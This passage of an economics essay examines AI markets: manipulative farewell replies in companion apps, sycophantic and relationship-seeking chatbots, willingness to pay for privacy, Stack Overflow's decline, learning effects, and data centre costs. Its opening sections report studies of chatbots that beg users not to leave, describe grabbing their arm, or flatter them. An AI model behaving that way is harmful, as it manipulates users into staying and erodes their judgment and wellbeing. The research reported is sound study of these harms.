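| Demands an answer before the user goes | 55 | 60 | 20 |
| Begs the user not to abandon it | 42 | 70 | 31 |
| Describes grabbing the user's arm | 63 | 74 | 37 |

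Every manipulative reply kept people in the conversation longer. Curiosity explained the effect of the hint, and anger led people to write more in response to the other replies. Enjoyment did not explain the effect of any of them. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply and found that 75% of the users had repeated that they wanted to leave.

Begging and grabbing are commercially risky because they make people want to quit the app and more inclined to think the company deserves a lawsuit. The hint kept users about six times as long as a neutral goodbye, with no detectable increase in their wish to quit or to see the company punished. Customers and courts may therefore push companies away from crude manipulation and towards a kind that works better and attracts less blame.

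Only 16% of the apps' manipulative replies hinted at something more to come, while about a third used begging or restraint. De Freitas and colleagues don't know whether developers chose these replies or whether they emerged from training. If companies start testing farewell replies for their effect on how long users stay and how many later quit, hints are likely to become more common.

These results come from a single conversation with a researcher's chatbot. Extra use is worth money to an app that shows advertisements, but it may only add to the computing bill of one that charges a flat monthly fee. People who read about a clingy chatbot may also react differently from people who have grown attached to one.

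### Do users tire of it or learn?

Users might reward bad behaviour at first and turn against it later. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 2,028 British adults who talked to an AI every weekday for four weeks. The researchers controlled how strongly the AI sought a personal relationship, which it did by, for instance, joking, simulating emotion or claiming experiences of its own. In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points.

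A company that trains its models on first reactions will therefore overestimate how much users like this behaviour in the long run, but it may not lose money. Over the month, people who had the relationship-seeking AI became sadder about ending their conversations and reported a stronger intention to seek AI companionship, though it had no measurable benefit for their psychological or social health. Like the social media users in Allcott and colleagues' study, they might keep using a product more than is good for them.

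Three weeks of using a sycophantic chatbot did not put people off it. Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none, and those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it 12 times. The sycophantic group felt increasingly understood by their chatbot, but became slightly less satisfied with their dealings with other people than the neutral group (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They spent as much time with others as before, so they would have had little reason to suspect that the chatbot was affecting their satisfaction.

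Users cannot penalise harmful behaviour they do not notice. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices solved problems with two chatbots, one more sycophantic than the other. Most could not tell them apart, and they rated both highly. Some users do notice sycophancy. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found serious concerns about it in about 9% of the online discussions it analysed. Some users began to doubt their own work once they realised that ChatGPT's praise was empty, while others valued its support.

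Users might also learn to discount the flattery. If a chatbot nearly always agrees, its rare objections are more informative than its agreement. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that this is why the chatbot brought opposing views closer together more among people who used AI at least weekly than among people who used it less. Frequent users may differ from other people in other ways, so the comparison can't establish that experience taught them to discount flattery. A user who has learned to ignore flattery also has less reason to switch to a chatbot that doesn't flatter.

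What people say they want also depends on the question they are asked. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) compared a model's original answers to personal questions with those of a retrained version. Users preferred the original answers when asked only for their immediate preference. More users chose the retrained version when the question took self-discovery into account, though not a clear majority. A company that collects only quick ratings would miss this difference.

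None of these experiments required anyone to buy an AI product or cancel a subscription. The closest thing to a purchase was choosing a chatbot for a later task, which was free. A preference between free versions may disappear when one costs more, so choices between paid plans are better evidence. But if two products have the same price and similar abilities, even a slight preference for the more flattering one could decide which one people use.

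Experiments on isolated individuals also leave out journalists, competitors' advertising and public complaints, which can matter more than the reactions of typical users. In 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering update to ChatGPT after public complaints. None of the experiments tested deployers, who buy AI for other people to use. A bank might pay extra for a model that tells its analysts when they are wrong, because their mistakes cost the bank money.

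## What people say they want from AI and what they will pay for

The experiments on flattery used free chatbots. Other researchers have put prices on features of AI products to measure willingness to pay, the most a person would pay for a feature. These researchers have mostly studied privacy, which protects the buyer, so their results provide little evidence of what people would pay for safeguards that protect others.

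### How to measure willingness to pay

In a discrete-choice experiment, people choose between products that differ in price and features, and researchers infer from their choices what each feature is worth to them. Suppose two chatbot plans are identical except that employees may read conversations on one of them. When both cost $20 a month, 61% choose the private plan. If the private plan's price rises to $25, 56% choose it, and at $31 people split evenly. The estimated willingness to pay for privacy is therefore $11 a month, the price difference that offsets its appeal.

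When several features vary at once, researchers usually fit an equation called a logit. Each plan gets a score, and if one plan's score is higher than the other's by D, the chance that someone chooses it is

1/(1 + e^(−D)).

In the example, privacy adds 0.44 to a plan's score and each dollar of price subtracts 0.04. Privacy is therefore worth 0.44/0.04 = $11.

People may exaggerate how much they would pay for something when they don't have to pay. An incentivised bid addresses this by using real money. A participant names the most she would pay, a computer draws a price at random, and she buys at that price if it is no higher than her bid. Suppose a privacy label is worth 12 coins to her. If she bids 8 and the price is 10, she misses the chance to buy the label for less than it is worth to her. If she bids 15 and the price is 14, she pays more than it is worth to her. She avoids both mistakes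 by bidding exactly 12, so her best strategy is to bid what the label is worth to her.

### What users would pay for privacy

Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American adults who use AI assistants. Each made six choices between hypothetical plans. On average they would pay $11.20 a month to stop humans from reviewing their conversations, $6.46 to avoid sponsored answers, and $2.97 to stop the company from training its models on what they wrote. For highly sensitive tasks, they would pay $15.24 to avoid human review.

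These sums are substantial but hypothetical. Only 18% of respondents had ever paid for a plan with better privacy, although more than 80% were concerned about how companies use their data. About 60% didn't know whether their assistant trained on their conversations. Those who did know used more privacy tools, such as temporary chats, even after accounting for their level of concern. Zou concludes that people are uninformed rather than indifferent. That may be right, but people who already intend to protect their privacy are also more likely to look up the policy.

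Privacy concerns may have little effect on what people do with AI. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 American adults which everyday tasks they would hand over to an AI agent. Trust in the agent and expected savings predicted their answers, but privacy concern did not when the analysis controlled for other factors.

Customers' wishes can also conflict with other people's safety. Zou's respondents would pay most to remove human review, but a reviewer might discover that a user is planning a fraud. A company that gave customers this privacy would have to find another way to catch such users.

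The market Zou describes is concentrated. ChatGPT is the main assistant for 58% of users and Google's Gemini for 25%, and Anthropic's Claude is third with 7%. Customers can still switch. Four in five have tried a second assistant, and 43% use different assistants for different kinds of task, but saved conversations and preferences make it harder to leave.

A good reputation may also spread slowly. Among people who had heard of Claude but not used it, 41% placed it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 76% of its users. Using it may have increased their trust, or they may have chosen it because they already trusted it. If use builds trust, a company that is more careful than its rivals will struggle to attract people who have never tried its product.

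### Paying for a guarantee

Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, used incentivised bids to test whether people would pay for proof that an AI system was secure. Their 610 participants could take a standard basket of products worth 20 coins (50 coins were worth a dollar) or let an AI personalise it, which raised its value to 35 coins. Personalisation required personal data, which might leak to a seller's pricing algorithm and raise a later price by 30 coins. For comparison, some participants faced the same extra charge from a lottery instead of a leak.

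When participants knew that the chance of the extra charge was 30%, about half chose the AI, whether the cause was a leak or a lottery. Among those who knew only that the chance was between 10% and 50%, 56% chose the AI when the risk came from a lottery, but only 34% did when it came from a possible leak of their age, sex and income. A company with good security could therefore win customers by publishing its leak rate, if people believed it.

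Participants then bid for a label that would guarantee no leak in a second round. The average bid was close to 15 coins, the theoretical optimum according to Erlei and colleagues. Nobody should bid more, because someone who pays 15 coins to use the AI safely is left with 20, the same as from the standard basket.

However, 15 is the best bid only for someone who would avoid the AI without the label. Someone who would use it anyway, and who cares only about money, should bid 9 when the chance of a leak is 30%, because she expects to lose 9 coins. In that condition, people who had chosen the AI bid 17.3 on average and people who had avoided it bid 13.2, although the theory predicts that those who avoided it would bid more. Bids could range from 0 to 30, so confused participants may have settled near the midpoint of 15. Bids were also about as high when the label removed the lottery as when it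 removed the leak, which suggests that people were mostly paying to avoid losing money.

The label was also better than any real one, since it guaranteed no leak and participants had no reason to doubt it. Erlei and colleagues therefore say the experiment gives an upper bound on what such labels can achieve. They note that Apple's privacy labels sometimes contradict what apps do, and that in earlier field experiments many shoppers would not pay even a modest premium for privacy. The stakes were small too, as 15 coins is 30 cents. The experiment supports the idea that buyers will pay for a safeguard they can verify, but real labels would still need someone to verify them.

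### Paying for a product you wish did not exist

Willingness to pay can overstate a product's value even when buyers are honest and well informed. It normally measures how much better off a person is with the product than without it while everyone else keeps it. If other people's use makes life worse for those without the product, people will pay to escape that harm.

Take a student whose friends all use the same app. Compared with a world without the app, she is $10 worse off using it and $50 worse off as the only one who doesn't. She would need $40 to quit alone, so by the usual measure the app is worth $40 to her. Yet she would pay $10 for it to disappear. In general,

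value of the product existing = value of having it while others do − harm from being left out,

which here is 40 − 50 = −$10.

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, measured both values with more than 1,000 American college students. Users wanted an average of $55 to give up TikTok for four weeks while others kept their accounts, and $47 to give up Instagram. The researchers also asked about closing the accounts of all participating students at a university, which they promised to do if two thirds of its students signed up. Users would pay an average of $24 for everyone, themselves included, to leave TikTok, and $6 for Instagram. By the formula above, the harm from being left out is $79 for TikTok and $53 for Instagram. The researchers concluded that 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would be better off if the platform did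 not exist.

When the researchers asked about map apps in the same way, users put a large positive value on the apps' existence. This suggests that the students' negative answers did not come simply from a dislike of technology companies or from leading questions. Students asked about Instagram put the chance of the mass closure happening at about 45%. Those who thought it more likely valued the platform even less, so doubts about the closure probably made the estimate too favourable to Instagram.

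A company can profit from such a trap. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that a producer can raise demand by making non-users worse off. Their example is Apple's green message bubbles, which mark out people without an iPhone. An AI company could do something similar by advertising that people who don't use its product will fall behind.

Nobody appears to have measured what AI users would pay to have everyone lose access. The closest evidence concerns teenagers' schoolwork. In *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents' educational decisions*, Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues measured what about 2,000 parents in the United States, Canada and Britain would pay for a three-month premium AI subscription for their child. According to *AI for homework*, a summary by the German research cluster ECONtribute, parents would pay $1.83 more for every 10-point rise in the percentage of other teenagers using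 AI. A rise from 20% to 80% increased the amount they would pay by about $11, or more than 60%.

University students report similar pressure. In *Towards an AI Buddy for every University Student* (2026), 58% said they would feel compelled to use an AI study companion if it gave others an advantage, though only 27% believed it would.

Demand for AI that rises with other people's use isn't always a trap. Parents may take other families' choices as a sign that AI works, and if it helped every child learn, they could all buy it and be better off. It becomes a trap if the children are competing for a fixed number of university places, or if they learn less by using AI but any family that stopped alone would be worse off.

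### What people want as citizens

People can also ask governments for safeguards that they can't buy. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries about rules for AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. Respondents chose between pairs of proposals that differed in their aim, who would develop the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international. This was also a discrete-choice experiment, but the proposals had no price.

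A proposal was 12.5 percentage points more likely to be chosen if it aimed at people's safety instead of innovation, and 2.9 points less likely if it put technology firms in charge instead of governments. The table shows both effects by country, in percentage points. An asterisk marks effects that were not statistically significant.

| Country | Safety instead of innovation | Firms instead of government |
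|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | +22.2 | −5.2 |
| Germany | +21.0 | −5.7 |
| United States | +16.8 | −2.8 |
| South Africa | +14.2 | +3.0* |
| Brazil | +9.3 | +2.6 |
| India | +3.0* | −1.6* |
| China | +1.3* | −10.5 |

Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that the public prefers government rules to self-regulation, but the average preference is slight. There was no clear preference for AI in the workplace, and Brazilians leaned towards self-regulation. Respondents cared much more about the aim of regulation than about who regulates. The results imply that people would choose a national proposal in which firms regulate for safety about 53% of the time, and one in which governments regulate for innovation about 44% of the time. Many people might therefore accept self-regulation if they believed that it would put safety first.

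The survey can't show how many people would prefer an unregulated market, because every proposal in it was for some kind of regulation. Answers to a separate question, whether AI requires regulation, give a hint. They averaged 5.3 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

The schoolwork experiment asked parents both what they would pay for AI and whether they supported school-wide rules or bans. The researchers told some of them about a study in which pupils who practised maths with GPT-4 later scored almost 20% lower in tests without it than pupils who had practised unaided. ECONtribute reports that this raised support for rules or bans from 44% to 57% but hardly changed what parents would pay. Some parents supported a ban while letting their own children use AI. Chicago Booth's *Parents trapped between circuits* says that 20% of these parents gave fear of their child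 falling behind as a reason.

These parents may have been consistent. A mother who cancels her son's subscription may put him at a disadvantage, whereas a school rule applies to his classmates too. No company can sell her that rule, so her purchases can't show that she wants it. A company that looked only at its sales would conclude that the warning had made no difference to her.

But it is easy to support a rule in a survey that doesn't mention its drawbacks. Safety rules might make AI more expensive or delay useful products, and Lundgren and Tallberg did not ask how much of either people would accept. They could have included a specific price increase or delay in each proposal, such as an extra $5 a month on every AI subscription.

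## What has happened to public knowledge since ChatGPT

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people have written far less on some public websites, and search engines have sent fewer readers to others. The most detailed record comes from Stack Overflow, a programming forum whose questions anyone can count by month. Programming was also one of the first kinds of work that chatbots did well.

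### The decline of Stack Overflow

*Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) estimates how much of the early decline was due to ChatGPT. Weekly posts (questions and answers) had already fallen from about 110,000 in 2016 to 60,000 in late 2022. Six months after ChatGPT's release, they were down to about 40,000, a drop that would have taken nearly three years at the earlier pace.

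A fall of a third could have other causes, such as a slump in the software industry. The researchers therefore compared Stack Overflow with four similar sites whose users had less reason or opportunity to switch to ChatGPT. Two were for mathematics, which ChatGPT was then bad at, and two were for programmers in Russia and China, where OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT. The researchers estimated that after six months, posts on Stack Overflow had fallen by 25% relative to the other sites. For example, if posts on those sites had fallen by 11%, we would expect Stack Overflow to have had about 53,300 posts a week without ChatGPT, and 40,000 is 25% below that.

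They regard this as a minimum, because some people on the comparison sites used ChatGPT too. The method assumes that all five sites would otherwise have moved in parallel, as they had before the release, so an event that affected only Stack Overflow would distort the result. Poleg mentions a 2023 strike by the site's moderators in *Questions Humans Still Ask*, but it began in June, after the comparison period. The same comparison doesn't work for later years, because chatbots have become good at mathematics and programmers in China have their own chatbots.

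The site's later figures are much more dramatic. Cornelißen (2026) took these counts from Stack Overflow's public database in October 2026 for *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat*.

| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (the peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (ChatGPT's release) | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

Published counts of new Stack Overflow questions for the same month can differ widely. For December 2025, PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) gives 3,314, Techzine's *Stack Overflow in freefall* gives 3,862 and Sherwood News gives 6,866. In early January 2026, Slashdot's *Stack Overflow Went From 200,000 Monthly Questions To Nearly Zero* (2026) put the monthly figure at about 300, probably by counting only the first days of January. The database omits deleted questions, so a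 count can shrink between queries, but this cannot explain why the December figure was higher in October than in August, when PPC Land published its count. Even the highest figure is 94% below the count for November 2022.

AI is the most likely main cause of the 99% fall in questions since November 2022, although nobody has measured its exact share. It did not start the decline, since the number of questions nearly halved between the 2014 peak and ChatGPT's release. Many programmers blame the site's strict moderation. PPC Land cites research on 968 posts by new users, 49% of which met obstacles such as closure, silence or unexplained downvotes. But moderation was already strict for years when the site received more than a million questions a year.

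AI's effect can be hard to isolate, as a smaller sister site shows. *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026) reports that questions on a forum for developers on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network, fell from 8,316 in 2022 to 873 in 2025. However, questions had already dropped by 64% during an earlier cryptocurrency slump, and another slump coincided with ChatGPT's arrival. The median wait for a first answer also rose, from 3.35 to 12.83 hours.

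### Which questions disappeared

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that the votes posts received changed little in the first six months, and that both novices and experts posted less, so the site was losing more than its worst material. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, used an AI model to sort 54,600 questions about the programming language Python by difficulty. Over three years, basic questions fell from 33.5% of the total to about 6.7%, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 53.8%.

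These shares don't tell us whether people asked more advanced questions, because the total was shrinking. The table applies the shares to the whole site's question counts for November 2022 and December 2025. It assumes that other languages changed as Python did. (The published shares do not add up to exactly 100%.)

| Difficulty | Share before | Share after | Monthly questions before | Monthly questions after |
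|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 33.5% | 6.7% | 36,600 | 280 |
| Intermediate | 53.3% | 35.1% | 58,200 | 1,460 |
| Advanced | 15.0% | 53.8% | 16,400 | 2,240 |

By these figures, advanced questions fell by 86%, even though their share more than tripled. Han and colleagues estimate a smaller overall decline, with the number of questions across 30 languages about 80% below what the earlier trend predicted. Advanced questions would then be 28% below trend. The number of advanced questions could have risen only if the total had fallen by less than 72%.

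The AI's difficulty labels are also imperfect. Four people rated 324 questions, but the researchers checked the AI's labels against only the 124 on which all four agreed, so we know less about how well it handled borderline cases. However, the code in people's questions also became more complex, which supports the general pattern.

According to Knowledge at Wharton, Neha Sharma and Simin Li found that questions combining topics in ways new to the site rose by about 1,672 a month in the months after ChatGPT's release, while questions on familiar combinations fell by about 10,669. The data end in 2023, and the increase cannot have lasted, since the whole site now receives fewer than 1,000 questions a month.

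The loss of basic questions may matter less than its size suggests. Han and colleagues found that it was concentrated in topics that already had plenty of material, and another explanation of how to write a loop adds little to public knowledge. But basic questions also bring in people who later answer harder ones, and someone who takes a first question to a chatbot misses the votes and answers that encourage this. *Good Question!* (Wachs, Röseler and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2022 experiment on 22,856 Stack Overflow users, in which the researchers anonymously upvoted some users' questions. Within four weeks, 18.4% of those users had answered someone else's question, compared with 16.3% of the others. Much of the difference arose because the upvote made a question more visible and so more likely to be answered.

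### Communities that held up better

AI could also help people contribute. *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (Kim, Vitale and colleagues, 2026) studied Stack Overflow users who had mostly asked questions before ChatGPT. Afterwards, they posted more answers on average, and the answers looked more like ones ChatGPT would write. Some may have used AI to write answers they could not have written alone.

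But only 611 of these users started answering, while 4,506 stopped. The average rose partly because the people who stopped had answered less than those who continued. Askers also accepted a smaller share of this group's answers than before. Users who had mostly answered questions wrote fewer answers, though askers accepted a larger share of them. The data end in November 2023, when the site still had many more users than it does now, and a resemblance to ChatGPT's style does not prove that anyone used it.

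Reddit, a network of discussion forums, has fared much better. Wachs and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Burtch and colleagues, who found no comparable fall in Reddit's programming communities and noted their stronger social ties. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) compares communities whose questions a chatbot could answer with those whose questions it could not. Its estimate rules out a decline of more than 3.4% soon after ChatGPT's release. However, other researchers had reported an 8.3% fall in Reddit's advice communities, and the larger changes came after the 2026 study's main period.

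If people visit a forum partly for company, a chatbot's answer replaces only part of what they came for. Stack Overflow discouraged chat and closed repeated questions, which made its archive useful but gave people little reason to stay once they could get answers elsewhere.

### Wikipedia and publishers

Wikipedia's readership has fallen, though by far less than the number of questions on Stack Overflow. PPC Land reports that human traffic fell by 8% in a year, while automated programs that copy the site's pages pushed total visits up. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, warned in October 2025 that fewer visits could mean fewer volunteers and donors. Kim and colleagues cite research showing that both views and edits declined more for articles that overlapped heavily with ChatGPT's answers. This suggests that AI displaces some work on Wikipedia, but it doesn't show how much. Researchers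 were already writing about Wikipedia's shortage of editors in 2013, long before ChatGPT.

Publishers face a more direct threat from AI Overviews, the summaries that Google puts above its search results. PPC Land describes a randomised experiment with 1,065 people using Chrome on desktop computers. When a summary appeared, they clicked on other websites 39.8% less often, but they didn't rate their searches any better. This is stronger evidence than a fall in traffic, which could also result from changes in the news or in how Google ranks pages.

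In January 2026 the Reuters Institute at Oxford reported that Google searches sent about a third fewer readers to more than 2,500 news sites in November 2025 than a year earlier. Total losses are smaller because search is only one source of readers. Teads, an advertising company, told investors that page views across its publishers fell 10–15% in the third quarter of 2025. Index Exchange, which runs an advertising marketplace, saw declines at 69% of its publishers during 2025, with health and education sites hit harder than news.

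Some publishers have closed. In April 2026 the German group Bauer announced that it would shut a digital subsidiary with 160 jobs, citing AI Overviews as one of three reasons. Overfishing.org, a non-commercial reference site, shut down after 21 years. Google says the clicks it still sends are of higher quality, but a publisher that depends on advertising needs those clicks to earn enough to make up for the missing ones. Index Exchange and Teads measured lost business, but a site can lose a lot of business before it publishes less, so the harm to public knowledge may appear later than the harm to publishers.

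### What people learn when they use AI

Public knowledge also depends on how much individuals learn, and randomised trials are better evidence of that than website traffic. In the most influential trial, Bastani and colleagues gave nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school different kinds of help with maths practice (*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, 2025). One group used an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4. A second used a tutor version with teachers' notes on each problem and instructions to give hints instead of answers. A third had only their books and notes.

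The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, but in a later exam without AI, its users scored 17% lower than pupils who had never had it. The tutor version raised practice scores by 127% and caused no significant harm in the exam. Pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot did not realise they had learned less. A company selling the ordinary chatbot would therefore get few complaints, while one selling the tutor would have to pay teachers to write notes.

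Other trials also suggest that results depend on design. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin et al., 2025) reports on 194 Harvard physics students who took one lesson with an AI tutor and another in class. They learned more than twice as much with the tutor, in less time. The tutor used solutions that the instructors had prepared, and revealed them one step at a time. But the students took the tests right after the lessons, so we don't know how much they remembered months later.

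In Nigeria, a World Bank team found that pupils who spent six weeks in an after-school programme with a chatbot and a teacher did better in English and other subjects than pupils who had no programme. The extra lessons may therefore account for part of the gain.

For programmers, the evidence is less encouraging. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a study by two Anthropic researchers, asked 52 software engineers to learn an unfamiliar programming tool and let half of them use an AI assistant. The AI group scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others, and did not finish significantly faster. People who asked the assistant to explain things did better than those who let it write the code. The trial did not require anyone to stop and learn, so it resembles how people use AI at work more closely than a school lesson does.

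### Who gets paid for public knowledge

AI companies depend on text that people wrote for one another. According to Wachs and colleagues, the network of forums that includes Stack Overflow contributed about 3.4 times as much text as Wikipedia to The Pile, a widely used collection for training language models. Paying for such text could help keep people writing it.

Some AI companies do pay for public knowledge. OpenAI, for example, signed a partnership with Stack Overflow in 2024. Sherwood News reports that Stack Overflow's annual revenue has roughly doubled since ChatGPT's release, to $115m, as it found ways to make money from its archive. Its annual loss shrank from $84m to $22m. Some of the revenue comes from selling software to businesses rather than from AI companies. The company's finances improved while its public forum almost stopped producing anything new. The AI companies' payments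 are mainly for old answers, so they give people little reason to write new ones.

The volunteers who wrote the answers receive none of this money. *Productivity gain, community strain* (Scholtz, Griva and colleagues, 2026) describes a moderators' strike, vandalism of posts, and disputes over compensation and credit after Stack Overflow announced its AI projects. The company admits in *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) that AI tools that use its answers don't always credit the people who wrote them.

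Its bargaining position is also weak, because contributors publish under a licence that lets anyone reuse their answers if they give credit and share any adaptations on the same terms. Reddit has more control over its material and has sued Anthropic for using it without permission. Yet Reddit still earns far more from advertising, which depends on visitors, than from data licensing. PPC Land puts the two at $549m and $36m in one quarter.

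Wikipedia's text is free for anyone to use, but the Wikimedia Foundation charges large companies for a fast and reliable feed of it. In January 2026 it named Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity among its customers. The money can pay for servers and staff, but the editors remain unpaid.

Large publishers have signed deals too. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2024 that its owner, News Corp, had an agreement with OpenAI that could be worth more than $250m over five years. That is more than $50m a year, or about half of one per cent of News Corp's annual revenue. Journalists benefit if the money helps to pay their salaries, but a small site like Overfishing.org has little chance of a similar deal.

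Writers get paid most directly when they own the rights. In a 2024 deal to license books for AI training, HarperCollins offered authors $2,500 per title and let them refuse. Negotiating separately over each forum answer would cost more than the answer is worth, which is the problem of bargaining costs that Coase described.

Paying volunteers might not work anyway. Wachs and colleagues review research in which payment tended to weaken people's wish to help, while symbolic recognition strengthened it. AI companies could pass on some recognition cheaply, for example by naming the author of an answer and letting users thank her. Users might welcome this, since 93% of respondents to Stack Overflow's survey said they needed to see sources to trust what an AI told them. But any new answers volunteers wrote as a result would also help a company's rivals.

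### Lost, or moved into private chats?

Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026) quotes a statement from the site's managers that knowledge is not disappearing and that people have only changed how they get to it. This is partly right. The archive still holds about 24 million questions and 36 million answers, and AI models have learned from them. A programmer who gets a working answer from a chatbot in ten seconds has lost nothing by not posting the question. In the company's 2026 survey, 64% of respondents said they visited less for simple questions, while 16% visited more to check the sources of AI answers. But the respondents probably still care about the site more than most programmers do.

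New information helps fewer people in a private chat than in a public answer. Suppose a chatbot suggests a fix that fails, and the user eventually finds one that works. Her solution stays in her chat history, whereas on a forum others could find it, criticise it, and add a warning when a software update made it obsolete. Cornelißen describes the same problem within companies, where five colleagues may ask an AI the same question and get five slightly different answers that nobody writes down.

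The AI company may train its next model on such chats, and the solution could then reach many people. But those people would have to use that company's product, and they could not see who had found the solution or whether anyone disagreed. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues warn that this would also favour whichever company already has the most users, because its rivals can't learn from its chats as they could from a public forum. Zou found that some users would pay to prevent such training, so part of the knowledge would not be shared even this way.

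In programming, AI can make up for some of the missing answers by reading documentation and source code, or by running code to see whether it works. Cornelißen considers it an open question whether that is enough for new tools. Researchers could test this by comparing how well the same model answers questions about software released before and after the forum's collapse.

Stack Overflow's decline fits the first step in the theory of knowledge collapse, in which people share less of what they learn. But a count of forum posts can't show whether people also understand less. To find out, researchers would have to test people on the same questions every few years, without letting them use AI, and compare occupations that adopted it early with those that adopted it late.

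## Who pays for the power, water and pollution of data centres

Complaints about data centres often mix three problems that need different remedies. A data centre may pollute the air, warm the climate or deplete a river without paying for the damage, which is an externality. It may also need new power lines, and the local utility may spread their cost over all its customers through prices that a regulator approves. Data centres also buy so much that they raise the price of some goods, such as electricity and memory chips, for everyone else.

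Economists do not count a price rise caused by demand as a market failure in itself. If a phone buyer pays $30 more because AI companies are bidding for the same memory chips, the chip maker gains that $30, and the higher price encourages it to build another factory, much as in Hayek's example of tin. By contrast, when fumes from a turbine give someone asthma, no one else gains what the patient loses.

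Higher prices can still hurt phone buyers. Android Authority reported in December 2026 that the research firm IDC expected the average smartphone price to rise by about 29% that year. This is a good reason to help people who can no longer afford a phone, but taxing data centres for the price rise would discourage a use of chips that buyers value more than phones. The case would be different if the few large memory makers were holding back production to keep prices high.

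### Electricity, carbon and water

American data centres used about 4.7% of the country's electricity in 2024 and could use between 9.5% and 15.3% by 2030, according to figures collected in *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (Qiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026). In 2023, AI servers used about 40 million of the 176 million megawatt-hours that these data centres consumed, or 23%, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*. AI's share has probably grown a lot since. Alex de Vries-Gao estimated in 2025 that AI could account for nearly half of data centres' electricity use worldwide by the end of that year. He based his estimate on the output of chip factories because companies rarely publish how much electricity their AI uses.

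The laboratory attributed 61 million tonnes of greenhouse gases to the electricity that data centres used in 2023. In *Environmental Burden of United States Data Centers in the AI Era*, Guidi and colleagues (2024) estimated 105 million tonnes for the year to August 2024. They matched each data centre to its local power supply and found that the electricity data centres used was 48% more carbon-intensive than the national average.

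Water is mostly a local problem. The laboratory estimated that data centres directly consumed 66 billion litres in 2023, less than American public water systems supply in half a day. But in The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, Google's data centres used 29% of the city's water in 2021. Data centres pay for their water, but the rates usually cover pipes and treatment, not the harm to other users when a river or aquifer runs low.

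### The carbon bill of one data centre

A data centre that draws 100 megawatts all year uses 876,000 megawatt-hours. If each megawatt-hour causes 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide and each tonne does $190 of damage, the damage is about $67m a year. At $70 per megawatt-hour, the power bill is about $61m, so the company pays less than half of what its electricity costs society.

These inputs are reasonable but uncertain. The Berkeley figures imply 0.35 tonnes per megawatt-hour, while the figures from Guidi and colleagues imply about 0.55. American industrial customers paid a little over $80 per megawatt-hour on average in 2024. At that price, the electricity bill would be slightly larger than the damage.

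The $190 comes from a 2023 estimate by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for a tonne emitted in 2020. It depends heavily on how much weight we give to harm in the distant future. The agency's alternative estimates of $120 and $340 would put the damage from this data centre at $42m and $119m. The central estimate rises to $230 for a tonne emitted in 2030, so $190 is somewhat low for a data centre running today.

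The source of power matters more than any of this. The table holds the damage at $190 per tonne and excludes natural gas leaks and emissions from building the equipment.

| Power supply | Tonnes of CO₂ per megawatt-hour | Damage per year |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | 1.0 | $166m |
| Small gas turbines | 0.55 | $92m |
| The mix in the example | 0.4 | $67m |
| 80% new clean power, 20% the same mix | 0.08 | $13m |
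| New clean power only | 0 | $0 |

Buying clean power does little to reduce total emissions unless the power comes from new sources. If a data centre buys the output of an existing nuclear plant, the plant's former customers may have to use more electricity from gas.

Suppose new clean power costs $20 more per megawatt-hour. The company would spend an extra $17.5m a year to prevent $67m of damage, so a company interested only in profit would do it if it got back more than 26% of the value of the prevented damage. Most American states put no price on carbon, so the main reason to pay is reputation, which can be worth something. Google reported that emissions from its data centres fell by 12% in 2024 while their electricity use rose by 27%, although the emissions figure gives it credit for clean power bought under contract, sometimes from other places.

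### What data centres add to household bills

The best evidence on bills comes from PJM, which runs the grid for about 67 million people between New Jersey and Illinois. PJM holds auctions that pay power plants to be available in later years. Monitoring Analytics, the market's independent monitor, recalculated three of these auctions, held between July 2024 and December 2025, as if there were no existing or expected data centres. It concluded that data centres accounted for $23.1bn of the $47.2bn total cost.

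That is $7.7bn for each year of supply. If 27 million households bear 40% of it, the average household pays about $9.50 a month. The real amount varies widely by utility and contract type.

Most of the added cost comes from higher electricity prices, which transfer money from customers to power plant owners and give those owners a stronger reason to build. But new plants can wait years for a grid connection, so households may pay high prices for a long time before supply catches up. Some of the expected data centres may also never be built, in which case customers will have paid to keep plants available for demand that never arrived.

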